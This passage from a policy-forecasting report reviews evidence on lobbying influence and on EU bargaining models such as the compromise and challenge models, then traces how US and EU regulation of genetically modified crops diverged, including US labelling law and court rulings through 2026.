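Resources can overlap with other advantages, so the team also estimated the effects of several factors together. Their model gives the probability that a side will get none, part or all of what it wants.

Sides defending the status quo had a .76 chance of success after two years with a weak resource position (the 20th percentile) and a .94 chance with a strong one (the 80th). The position of the president's administration mattered much more. Defenders had a .88 chance of success when the administration was not seeking change and a .29 chance when it was. Sides that wanted change had a .24 chance when the administration was not defending the status quo and a .06 chance when it was. Having a strong resource position instead of a weak one raised their chance from .17 to .32.

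The raw counts tell the same story.

| Administration's position | Issues | Significant change within two years | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought change | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |
| Took no active side | 68 | 9 (13%) | 16 (24%) |
| Defended the status quo | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) |

Presidents choose which fights to enter, and some of the changes they sought may have been likely anyway. This matters less for prediction than for causal claims, because a president's public position is usually known well before the result. Opposition from members of Congress and organised interests had no reliable effect in either model.

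The effects of the president and all the other factors weaken over four years. The models' pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the factors add nothing to the overall success rate as a predictor, fell from .29 to .16 for defenders and from .11 to .04 for sides seeking change. After four years, the estimated effect of extra resources for sides seeking change was close to zero. The effects weaken partly because presidents leave office. In 1997, for example, a Clinton appointee limited how much land mining companies could use to process ore, and the Bush administration later rescinded the limit. One of Baumgartner's slides is titled "These models don't work very well". The pseudo-R² values measure fit to the issues the team used to build the models, so forecasts of new issues would probably be less accurate.

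### Why money shows so little effect

Well-funded sides tend to face well-funded opponents. The correlation between the two sides' resources was .44 on issues where policy stayed the same and .40 on issues where it changed. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.) Members of the Power 25, *Fortune* magazine's former list of the lobbies that Washington insiders rated most powerful, opposed one another on 17 of the 98 issues. Strong groups also mobilise when a threat looks serious, so heavy spending can indicate a hard fight more than a likely victory.

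Coalitions also mix rich and poor groups. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, who had some of the highest long-distance bills. The companies paid for the whole campaign, which failed. Drug companies and AIDS activists, usually opponents, lobbied together successfully for federal money to buy medicines, with each company contributing $5,000 and each activist group $500. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so where rich and poor groups are allies, a single group's wealth is a weak predictor of whether it will win.

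The third explanation is that the status quo already reflects earlier victories. Baumgartner reasons that if policy equals the balance of power plus chance, then a change in policy equals a change in power plus chance. The balance of power hardly changes over a few years, so policy changes should look random even if the powerful wrote the original policy. In one example from the book, the US government for years guaranteed student loans made by banks, which collected fees with no risk of loss and only had to prevent change.

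If that is right, the 50% figures do not refute Olson or Stigler, whose models concern the policies that groups obtain over the long run. The result would also apply less well to new technologies, where industry may not yet have won any rules and the status quo may be the absence of a law. Money could therefore have more influence on an early fight over such a technology than the 98 issues suggest, because that fight settles the first version of the policy. The study cannot test this, since nearly all its issues concerned existing programmes.

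The study also does not cover issues that lobbyists never worked on. None of its issues concerned raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits, and the organisations that supplied the issues were richer than the other participants. Wealth may have more influence on which fights take place than on who wins them.

The 19 issues with large imbalances, where one side was richer by at least one standard deviation on the team's index, offer a more direct test. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where the side seeking change was richer, and on 1 of the 7 where the defenders were. The manuscript cites this as evidence that the wealthy side tends to win, but only the defenders' results fit that claim. The change rate of 5 in 12 is about the same as the 40% for all contested issues. Predicting that the richer side would win was right on 11 of the 19 issues, while predicting no change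 was right on 13. Even the defenders' record could be luck, because a status quo that survives 60% of the time would survive at least 6 of 7 fights about one time in six.

Using the same 98 issues, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) found in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* that unopposed businesses were much more likely to reach their goals than other unopposed groups. This fits Wilson's client politics, in which the beneficiaries win because the people who lose out do not organise. Such cases were rare, however, and when there was opposition, business did worse than citizen groups. Its success also varied with the type of opponent. Business won 9 of its 11 contests with labour unions, but only 9 of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups.

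Asking insiders who is powerful may not help a forecaster much. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. Organisations with larger political budgets were rated as more influential, both by themselves and by others, but were less likely to get the policies they had asked for. In the 98-issue study, the number of Power 25 members on a side correlated at −.03 with success after two years.

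### A larger test with a different answer

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the 98-issue study. Their 1,779 cases were policy changes that national polls had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and they checked whether each was adopted within four years. They estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They then coded the positions of groups on the Power 25 lists and of ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and combined them in one index:

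ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Groups that were only somewhat in favour or against counted as half. The logarithms make each extra group matter less than the one before.

The estimated chance of adoption was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a policy and none favoured it, and 47% when interest groups strongly favoured it. Support among affluent people had a similar effect, raising the rate from about 18% when one in five favoured a policy to about 45% when four in five did. Once the model included both factors, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Business groups had substantial influence, and mass-membership groups had little.

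The finding about middle-income people drew most of the criticism, partly because they usually want the same things as the affluent, which makes it hard to tell whose views policy follows. In *When do the rich win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the work to see how often the rich prevail. Enns, a political scientist, lists them among researchers who find that policy responds to different income groups in similar ways. Gilens (2016), replying to another critic's simulation, saw no reason to think the high correlation between the two groups' preferences had biased the results.

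Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticizes a method from Gilens's earlier work, which examined only policies on which income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Affluent support must therefore be above 10% on policies the affluent favor more than the poor do, and below 90% on policies they favor less. This selection creates two sets of cases with different distributions of support, and combining them can hide or reverse a relationship that exists in each, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Enns argues that the data cannot show which income group has more influence, but also finds that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups' positions.

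That dispute has little effect on the estimate for interest groups, because the estimate hardly depends on the income comparison. The coefficient on group positions was .59 when they were the only predictor and .56 when the model also included the two opinion measures.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* attributes the conflict between the two studies to the different groups they cover. Gilens and Page followed the biggest lobbies, which can afford a constant presence in Washington, while the 98-issue study covered a wider range of organisations, many of them smaller. The Power 25 result casts doubt on this explanation because the Power 25 are largely the same big lobbies. However, Gilens and Page's index subtracts the powerful groups on the opposing side, and the −.03 figure does not.

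A simpler explanation is that the effect is real but small. Group positions alone explained 2.8% of the variation in the outcomes Gilens and Page studied, a correlation of about .17. In the 98-issue study, the correlation between a side's overall resources and its success was .08. With only 98 issues, chance can easily shift a correlation by .1, so the two studies may be measuring the same weak relationship.

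*How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025) reviews a decade of newer research that is better at separating cause from coincidence, and concludes that lobbying does influence policy. It describes lobbyists trading money for access, changing officials' positions by supplying information, and building public support or coalitions. Lobbying can matter a great deal to the people affected and still add little to a forecast. Gilens and Page's three factors together explained 7.4% of the variation. For proposals with about a 30% chance of adoption, a forecaster who always says 30% has a Brier score of 0.21, and explaining 7.4% of the variation would lower it to roughly 0.19.

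## Splitting the difference tested on European Union decisions

Halfway results were rare in Washington, where only 13 of the 98 lobbying issues ended in modest change. A rule that predicts compromise should work better in the European Union, where the same governments negotiate year after year and prefer not to outvote anyone, and where about nine in ten of the Commission's proposals eventually become law. For hundreds of EU disputes, political scientists have recorded what each participant wanted and what the law finally contained, so researchers can measure how far a predicted compromise was from the actual result.

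### Turning a negotiation into numbers

The main dataset is Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU). Its first version covers 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals that the Council of national ministers discussed in 1999 and 2000. Researchers interviewed more than 150 experts, typically officials who had followed the talks from inside, for an average of 100 minutes each. According to *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, a proposal qualified only if the news service Agence Europe had mentioned it and an expert confirmed that it had caused some controversy. The expert then listed the disputed issues, put the two most extreme positions on each at 0 and 100, and placed the other actors and the outcome on that scale. The actors were the 15 governments of the time, the Commission and the Parliament. The expert also rated from 0 to 100 how important each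 issue was to each actor, which is called salience.

Arregui Moreno (2006), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process*, gives an example from fishing policy. In December 1998 the Commission proposed stricter conditions for subsidies to renew fishing fleets. One dispute was over how much old tonnage a country had to scrap for every 100 tonnes of new boats. An expert placed the positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Most governments wanted to keep the existing figure of 100 tonnes (0 on the scale), while Britain wanted 150 to 180 tonnes (100 on the scale). The expert put the Commission's figure of 130 tonnes at 90 and a suggested compromise of 115 tonnes at 50, so the scale measures political distance more than tonnage. The existing figure stayed, so the outcome was 0.

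Published accounts disagree about the date of the actors' positions that the experts reported. Arregui Moreno writes that these were the positions actors held immediately after the Commission introduced its proposal. Schneider, Finke and Bailer describe the same data as positions held shortly before the Council adopted its common position, its formal agreed text. Prediction is easier at the later date, because by then the actors have heard one another's arguments. If the second description is right, a forecaster at the start of a fight should expect larger errors than the published ones.

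DEU has since grown. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud) presents the third version, which covers 141 proposals and 363 issues between 1999 and 2019. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui 2026) adds 113 issues from the 2019 to 2024 Parliament, with positions for its party groups. Researchers have used the larger collections mostly to study which governments succeed and who sides with whom. *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui 2025) cites two comparisons of bargaining models, from 2006 and 2010. Both use the original 66 proposals, so the best-known error figures describe a union of 15 members rather than today's 27.

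### The compromise model and where it comes from

If actor i has position xᵢ, power pᵢ and salience sᵢ, the compromise model's forecast is

Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ × xᵢ) ÷ Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ).

Suppose three actors are negotiating over a safety rule, with no rule at 0 and the strictest proposal at 100.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 0 |
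| B | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 600 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | | 73 | 2,400 |

The forecast is 2,400 ÷ 73, or about 33. The plain average of the three positions is 47, and the split-the-difference rule gives 50.

Van den Bos, who proposed the model in 1991, reasoned that the government chairing the Council would look for a solution acceptable to everyone. The political scientist Christopher Achen later connected it to the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the actors' gains over what they would get if talks failed. Suppose failure costs every actor D, and an agreement at x costs actor i the amount sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². The gain from agreeing is then D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². Raising each gain to the power pᵢ, to allow for unequal strength, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

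Σ pᵢ ln(D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)²).

When D is much larger than any loss from an agreement, ln(D − L) is close to ln D − L/D. Maximising the sum then means minimising Σ pᵢsᵢ(x − xᵢ)², and the minimum is at the weighted average above.

The compromise model approximates the Nash solution well only when failure to agree is costly. Take two actors at 0 and 100 who care equally, the first with three times the power of the second. The compromise model predicts 25. The exact Nash solution is 27 if failure costs each of them four times as much as total defeat on the issue, and 34 if it costs the same as total defeat. If failure leaves the status quo in place, and the status quo is 0, the first actor has nothing to gain from a deal and the outcome is 0. The model therefore suits fights in which everyone needs some law, but not those in which a powerful side would be happy with none.

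### The 2006 contest

*The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König, 2006) compares models of EU decision-making using the first DEU data. Some of the models follow the formal procedure. In these models, if the status quo is 0 and the government whose vote is needed prefers 30, that government will accept anything up to 60, because 60 is as far from 30 as 0 is. A Commission that wants 100 will therefore propose 60. Other models ignore the order of moves and treat the talks as one large bargain, and a third group mixes the two approaches.

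*Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the book's concluding chapter, found that bargaining models predicted better than procedural ones, and that mixed models did worse the more procedure they included. The compromise model predicted best, and the unweighted average often beat models with much more elaborate theories. The chapter's explanation is that EU governments try to decide unanimously even when a qualified majority, a large majority weighted by country size, would be enough. Their alliances also shift from issue to issue, so a government that exploits a weak opponent today may need its help next month.

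Arregui Moreno reports the average errors of three of the models:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 23.5 | 154 |
| Exchange | 25.2 | 137 |
| Challenge | 28.8 | 154 |

In the exchange model, two actors trade concessions, each giving way on the issue it cares less about. Accounts of Brussels politics often describe such trades, but in these data the simulated trades did about twice as much harm as good to the actors outside the deal. This may be why the model did not improve on a simple compromise.

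An error of 23.5 points is large, about the distance between "slightly strengthened" and "half of what the reformers wanted". The error also varied by type of issue. On 19 issues with a true numerical scale, such as a sum of money, the compromise model missed by 17.6 points on average. On 26 either/or issues, where a measure was included or left out, it missed by 38.1. When only two options are available, an average of positions will usually fall between them, so a forecaster needs a probability for each option.

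A low average error also doesn't mean that a model often comes close to the outcome. Across all 162 issues, Schneider, Finke and Bailer found that a version of the Nash solution weighted by salience had the lowest average error, 19.5 points, but came within 10 points of the outcome only 45% of the time. The median actor's position missed by 27.2 points on average, yet it was exactly right on a third of the issues, compared with 19% for the weighted Nash solution. The median always matches a position that some actor holds, which helps when one camp wins outright.

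### The challenge model and its record

The challenge model, the weakest in the table above, has the most famous forecasting record. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed it and has used versions of it to advise governments and companies. It represents negotiation as a series of attempts to make others change position, and it uses the same three inputs as the compromise model.

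At the start, every actor expects the outcome to be the weighted median, the position with half of the total weight on either side. Each actor then considers challenging each of the others. The chance that the target resists equals its salience sⱼ, between 0 and 1. If the target resists, the challenger wins with a probability p that depends on both sides' weight and allies. The value of a challenge is

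sⱼ × [p × gain + (1 − p) × loss] + (1 − sⱼ) × gain.

With a salience of 0.5, a 60% chance of winning, a gain of 20 from success and a loss of 20 from defeat, a challenge is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. The actor issues the challenge if this exceeds what it expects from leaving the target alone. An actor that receives several challenges responds to the one that requires the smallest move. The process usually takes about three rounds, and the forecast is the weighted median of the final positions.

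The fishing dispute shows how this can go wrong. The weighted median of the opening positions was 0, which was also the outcome. But Britain, Denmark, Austria and the Commission were far from the expected result, so the challenge model treated them as willing to take risks. In the simulation, they broke up the majority for the old rule, and the forecast moved to 64. The compromise model predicted 36 and the exchange model 21. A second dispute in the same proposal was over whether subsidies should depend on meeting fleet targets. The outcome was 70, and the challenge model (65) and the compromise model (68) were both close.

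On the full set, the challenge model was only a little better than the procedural models and clearly worse than the compromise model. In an earlier test on 16 issues, published in 1994, the challenge model had come out slightly ahead. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attribute that result to luck in a small sample.

Claims of about 90% accuracy for Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts go back to work for the CIA, which the agency's analyst Stanley Feder described in 1995. Feder wrote that conventional analysts and the model both often hit the target, but that the model hit the bull's-eye twice as often. That is a real advantage in precision, but an accuracy rate can't be compared with an average error, because it depends on how close a forecast must be to count as correct and on how easy the questions were. The CIA comparison was also with analysts' written judgements, whereas the EU test compared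 the model with arithmetic on the same expert inputs. Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for each actor's position and salience, whichever formula combines them.

The EU contest tested an old version of Bueno de Mesquita's model. In 2011 he published a new version and reported that it beat its rivals in most tests on EU data, particularly where the politics was competitive and coercive. Contested technology fights in Washington may fit that description better than routine business in Brussels does. But he was testing his own model on data that were already public, which is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

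### A second test, with the status quo included

The compromise model also came first on a separate set of 35 issues from the EU's reforms of its budget and economic rules between 1997 and 2013. Each issue is scored from 0 for the status quo to 100 for the most ambitious reform, so the model can be compared directly with a guess that nothing will change.

| Prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
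| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, assuming failure is very costly | 20.0 |
| Plain average of positions | 20.3 |
| Nash solution, ignoring the status quo | 20.7 |
| Smallest possible worst loss | 30.7 |
| Procedural model, counting the status quo | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, counting the status quo | 47.9 |
| Nothing changes | 59.3 |

The prediction with the "smallest possible worst loss" is the outcome that hurts the worst-off actor least. With equal salience, that is the midpoint between the extremes, so the rule in effect splits the difference. Its forecasts on these issues were nearly all close to 50, and its error was 12 points larger than the compromise model's. Only 15 of the 35 issues ended in a middle position. The average of all actors' positions does better because it reflects how many actors are at each end.

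Weighting positions by power and salience adds much less. The compromise model was closer to the outcome than the plain average on 16 issues, further away on 15 and equally close on 4. Schneider, Finke and Bailer's salience model makes the opposite assumption to the compromise model, that actors who care more are impatient and so get less, and it too was only about 1.5 points better than its unweighted counterpart. A forecaster who knows everyone's position but has no good measure of power loses little accuracy by taking a plain average.

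Models that counted the status quo predicted far too little change. One reason is that governments vote on a whole law. A finance minister who disliked one clause could keep the old one only by blocking the whole package, which during the euro crisis could have delayed bailouts. The relevant status quo is therefore what would follow if the entire proposal failed.

The figures also depend on the coders' judgement of what a law does. In 1997 Germany and the Netherlands wanted to excuse excessive deficits automatically only when a country's economy had shrunk by at least 2% in a year, while France, Italy and Belgium wanted ministers to remain free to decide. The final regulation contained the 2% figure, but a later paragraph let ministers excuse milder recessions too, so the coders put the outcome at 50 rather than at the German position.

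### Do rough data favour averages?

Experts' placements are estimates whose margin of error no one can calculate. In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), Slapin argued that errors in them could have decided which model won. He simulated 150 issues on which one actor made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another, so the procedural model was the true one. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and checked whether a regression would identify the right model. With a typical error of 2 points, it always did. With an error of 4 points, it did so in 77% of 1,000 runs, and with an error of 8 points, in fewer than 2%. The Nash solution won because it is close to an average, in which errors partly cancel out, whereas a procedural prediction can depend on a single misplaced actor.

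Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, replied that Slapin had assumed an unrealistic spread of preferences. Their simulations, which followed the pattern in actual EU data, showed that if a procedural model were true, it would have predicted best even with large measurement errors. They still advise against discarding procedural models. Junge and König (2007), in *What's Wrong With EU Spatial Analysis?*, had already found that procedural predictions depend more on how researchers measure preferences than on which institution they assume makes the offer.

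Results on the 35 economic issues give Slapin some support. When researchers added noise to the positions, the procedural model that had ranked second fell to third from last. But the dispute is mainly about how the EU works. Even if the procedural account is true, an average is the better tool for prediction, because it holds up when its inputs are slightly wrong and outside forecasters will have worse information than the experts in these interviews.

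### Only adopted proposals

A more serious limit for forecasting is that the 2006 contest included only proposals that had reached a final decision. It left out those the Commission withdrew and those still undecided when data collection ended. The contest therefore tested only how well the models predicted what a law would contain if it passed.

Assuming that a proposal will pass adds little error in the EU, where most do. If the compromise model predicts 40 and one proposal in ten fails and leaves policy at 0, the failures add about 4 points to the average miss. In the US Congress, where very few bills pass, the same forecast would almost always be wrong by 40 points. Even on the contested Washington issues, "no change" was the most common single result. A forecaster should first estimate the chance that anything passes and use a compromise model only to predict the content.

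### The data protection fine

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is a technology case in which the institutions' positions on fines were numbers. The previous rules, from 1995, had left penalties to each country. In January 2012 the Commission proposed a maximum fine for companies of 2% of worldwide annual turnover. The Parliament voted for 5% in March 2014, and the Council settled on 2% in June 2015. Negotiators for the three institutions agreed on 4% that December, and the regulation became law in 2016.

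On a scale with 2% at 0 and 5% at 100, the outcome is 67.

| Prediction | Maximum fine | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between 2% and 5% | 3.5% | 17 |
| Plain average of the three institutions | 3.0% | 33 |
| Compromise model | 2.9% | 36 |
| The Parliament gets its way | 5.0% | 33 |
| The Council gets its way | 2.0% | 67 |

The compromise figure uses the voting-power scores that Arregui Moreno found most accurate for this type of procedure (100 for the Council, 45 for the Parliament and 0 for the Commission) and assumes that the Council and the Parliament cared equally about the fine. A full version would use each government's own position instead of a single figure for the Council. To produce 4%, the Parliament's weight would have to be twice the Council's, so its members would have had to care more than four times as much about the fine as the Council did. The scores may also understate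 the Parliament's power. When Slapin corrected for measurement error in the second DEU dataset, the estimated influence of the Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled.

The midpoint did best, but how well it did depends on the units. The law also sets a ceiling in euros, which applies when it is higher than the percentage. The Commission and the Council had proposed €1 million, the Parliament €100 million, and the result was €20 million. The midpoint, €50.5 million, is about two and a half times the result. The proportional midpoint, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, is €10 million, half the result. The 4% ceiling applies only to the more serious breaches, and the ceiling for the others is 2%, the Council's number. Both that structure and the final figure would have been hard to predict from the opening positions, even though everyone expected a law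 to pass.

### Why an expected split invites exaggeration

A side that expects the difference to be split has a reason to ask for more than it wants. To end up at t when the opponent asks for a, it should ask for 2t − a. With the Council asking for 2%, a Parliament that wanted 3.5% should have asked for 5%, and one that wanted 4% should have asked for 6%. The Council would have had the same reason to start lower than it wanted. The final figure doesn't show whether the Parliament's 5% was what it really wanted.

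Governments sometimes exaggerate their positions in EU talks. Asked why governments had been so far apart on a directive about cocoa and chocolate, one official told Arregui Moreno's colleague, "At the start of the negotiations, the positions tend to be more extreme". Exaggerating is harder when outsiders can check a government's interests. Researchers generally treat the positions in the economic reforms as sincere, partly because public statistics on debt and deficits show what each country stood to gain.

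Labour economists have studied the problem most closely in wage arbitration, where an outsider sets the pay of workers who are not allowed to strike, such as police officers. If arbitrators split the difference, each extra dollar the union demands raises the award by 50 cents, and neither side has a reason to make concessions before the hearing. In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. The arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged, so an unreasonable offer is likely to lose.

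Henry Farber argued in 1981 that awards near the midpoint of the two sides' offers do not prove that arbitrators split the difference. Unions and employers can usually guess what an arbitrator will think fair, and each makes an offer somewhat more favourable to itself. The award then falls near the middle because both sides set their offers around the award they expected. When Farber and Max Bazerman later gave practising arbitrators invented cases with varying facts and offers, the arbitrators relied on both the facts and the offers, but gave the offers less weight the further apart they were.

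If the same thing happens in lawmaking, the midpoint predicts well when both sides have a realistic idea of the likely result and fails when one of them takes a position for show. Such a bluff shifts a weighted average less. In the three-actor example, suppose C would be content with 70 but demands 100 as a tactic. The bluff moves the weighted average from 25 to 33 and the midpoint from 35 to 50.

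## Genetically modified crops: opposite outcomes in the United States and Europe

Genetically modified crops contain genetic material that scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example to help a plant survive a weedkiller or resist insects. The first to be traded in bulk, Roundup Ready soybeans and Bt corn, reached world markets in 1996. By 2003 more than 50 modified varieties were on sale in the United States, while farmers in the European Union grew almost none, according to Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003). A forecast of moderate rules would have been wrong for both, but more accurate for Japan, China and Brazil, whose rules fell between the two.

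### Opposite defaults

In the mid-1980s the United States and Europe had similar policies. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* still treats as the starting point for US rules. The framework left regulation of the new crops to three existing agencies under laws already in force. Opponents who wanted stricter rules therefore needed Congress to pass a new law, and most bills fail.

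From 1990 the EU moved towards stricter approval rules for genetically modified organisms. A new crop stayed off the European market until officials approved it, so opponents only had to prevent a decision, and in the late 1990s they did. Five member governments, the European Commission or both held up every pending application, according to a later trade ruling as summarised on InforMEA, a United Nations site on environmental treaties. Nobody formally adopted the halt, but Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to approve nothing more until the EU had stricter rules.

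The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that it had halted approvals. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had done so from June 1999 to August 2003, causing undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also ruled against bans that some member states had kept on products the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. These findings appear in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's record of the case.

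The victory changed little in European fields. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004 and said the ruling would have no practical effect. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later the two sides suspended the proceedings, and USTR still lists the case as pending.

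In 2015 the EU passed Directive 2015/412, which lets each member state ban the growing of modified crops in all or part of its territory. Tagliabue (2020), an independent researcher who thinks the category "GMO" is unscientific, finds it paradoxical that Europe bans cultivation in practice but imports very large quantities of modified grain and legumes as animal feed. To predict whether Europe would "accept" modified crops, a forecaster would have needed to know whether that meant growing them or importing them as feed.

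### Does the interest-group account fit?

The theories of Olson and Stigler suggest that a few seed companies with a lot at stake should beat millions of mildly worried shoppers. That fits the United States but not Europe. Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, attribute the difference to how well each side could organise. Europeans were angrier about the technology, which helped campaigners mobilise. The campaigns then split the producers. Food processors and retailers, who were more exposed to pressure from shoppers than seed companies, came to support stricter rules. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food makers stayed united.

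Bernauer's book adds an institutional explanation. EU governments could adopt stricter national rules, and doing so threatened to break up the common market in food. Governments that favoured the technology repeatedly gave in because they thought a disrupted market would harm them more than a strict rule. American states had much less freedom to act alone, so they could put less pressure on Washington.

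Europe's food scares can explain at most part of the difference between European and American regulation, though *Why Does Biotech Regulation Differ So Much Between The US And EU?* notes that people often blame them for it. European rules began to tighten around 1990, but the British government did not announce a probable link between mad cow disease and human deaths until 1996. The scare may help explain the halt on approvals, but not why the two systems first diverged.

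In *On Butterflies and Frankenstein* (2011), Swinnen and Vandemoortele present a model in which a temporary scare or a small difference in consumer tastes can have lasting effects, because producers lobby to keep rules that protect them. Bernauer rejects protectionism as the cause of Europe's strict rules. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because protectionism can help preserve rules it did not create. Bernauer lists growing opposition among European farmers as a reason not to expect a reversal.

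Almost any difference between the United States and Europe could be used to explain just two outcomes, so a harder test is whether someone could have used the interest-group account to predict them. In 1986 that would have been very difficult. *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow 2009) recounts that European officials were promoting biotechnology as a symbol of progress, and the simple interest-group prediction was also favorable to the technology. A forecaster could have looked up how much freedom EU governments had and used polls to measure consumers' distrust. But nobody could observe whether retailers would break with the seed companies until the products arrived in 1996, only two or three years before the halt.

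Bernauer did make predictions about the following years, and his book went to press in May 2003, before most of the results were known.

| Prediction in 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The EU is unlikely to reverse its policy in the next few years | Approvals resumed in 2004, but cultivation stayed close to zero |
| The United States will stay permissive in the next few years | It did, and Congress required no labels until 2016 |
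| The WTO is likely to uphold the EU's strict rules | The panel ruled against the delays and the national bans |
| If US rules ever tighten, large states will probably start it with measures such as mandatory labels | Vermont, one of the smallest states, started it |

The first two predictions were right, but a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate. The third was bolder and was wrong about the ruling, although the EU's approval law survived. The fourth was partly right about the mechanism but wrong about the kind of state.

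### Labels in America

American campaigners also sought labels on genetically modified food, and in November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required them. Supporters initially outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Opponents then raised $45.6 million against the supporters' $8.9 million, according to Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012). Monsanto alone gave $8.1 million, while the supporters' largest donor, the Organic Consumers Association, gave $1.7 million (Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*).

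The measure lost 51.4% to 48.6% (6,442,370 votes to 6,088,713), according to UC Law SF's *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012). That was closer than the 53% to 47% news outlets reported the next morning. One organiser told WGBH, in *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012), that the campaign "couldn't get up on the air". Food Safety News also faulted supporters for writing and explaining the measure poorly.

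The richer side won on Proposition 37, as people who bet on the stronger lobby would expect, but it was also defending the status quo. Defenders of the status quo who had much more money than their opponents also tended to win on the 98 Washington issues, and Proposition 37 alone cannot show how much the money mattered. It does show that forecasting a ballot measure from early polls is risky, since support fell by about 18 points once the opposition campaign began.

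The California labelling campaign had failed, but Vermont, a much smaller state, passed a labelling law in 2014. Many food companies then began printing phrases such as "partially produced with genetic engineering" on their packages to comply with it and prepare for similar laws elsewhere, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA releases GMO labeling proposal using bioengineered language instead of genetically modified* (2018).

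In July 2016, Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national disclosure standard for bioengineered food and overrode state labelling laws, as a later Congress would be asked to do with state AI laws. *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the terms. Manufacturers could disclose with words, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code. The law exempted restaurants and very small manufacturers, and meat did not count as bioengineered merely because the animal had eaten modified feed. Failing to disclose was prohibited, but USDA could not recall the food.

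USDA's 2018 rule weakened the labeling requirement further. It required the word "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO", and exempted refined food if tests could no longer detect the modified material. The department's own study had found that digital links did not give shoppers adequate access to the information, but USDA kept them, saying the law left it no choice, and added a text-message option. The rule became fully mandatory in January 2022.

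Campaigners and grocery retailers sued, and farm groups, including two that represent sugar beet growers and producers, joined the case to defend the rule. In October 2025 the appeals court accepted USDA's choice of word but ruled that the department had made a legal error by exempting refined food. It also ordered the lower court to cancel the digital and text-message options. On 3 August 2026 the lower court cancelled all three provisions, effective 1 January 2028, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026).

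| Campaigners' demand | 2018 rule | From 2028, unless USDA changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A mandatory label | Yes, nationwide | Yes |
| Familiar wording | No, "bioengineered" | No |
| Information on the package itself | Optional | Yes, as words or a symbol |
| Refined food included | No, if the material is undetectable | Yes |
| States free to set their own rules | No | No |

The campaigners moved further from their opening position than the companies did. The 2018 rule fully met only one of their five demands, mandatory disclosure, which companies had spent $45.6 million to defeat in California. Someone who thinks disclosure matters more than the other four demands combined would conclude that the companies moved further. The court order will give the campaigners two more demands, but USDA may take one back. It told the court that its mistake in exempting refined food was minor and that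 it could adopt the same exemption under a different part of the law, according to Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026).

A forecaster who correctly predicted Proposition 37's defeat in 2012 would have been wrong to conclude that genetically modified food would stay unlabelled in the United States. National labelling became mandatory in 2022, and courts were still changing the requirements in 2026.

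### Europe reopens the question

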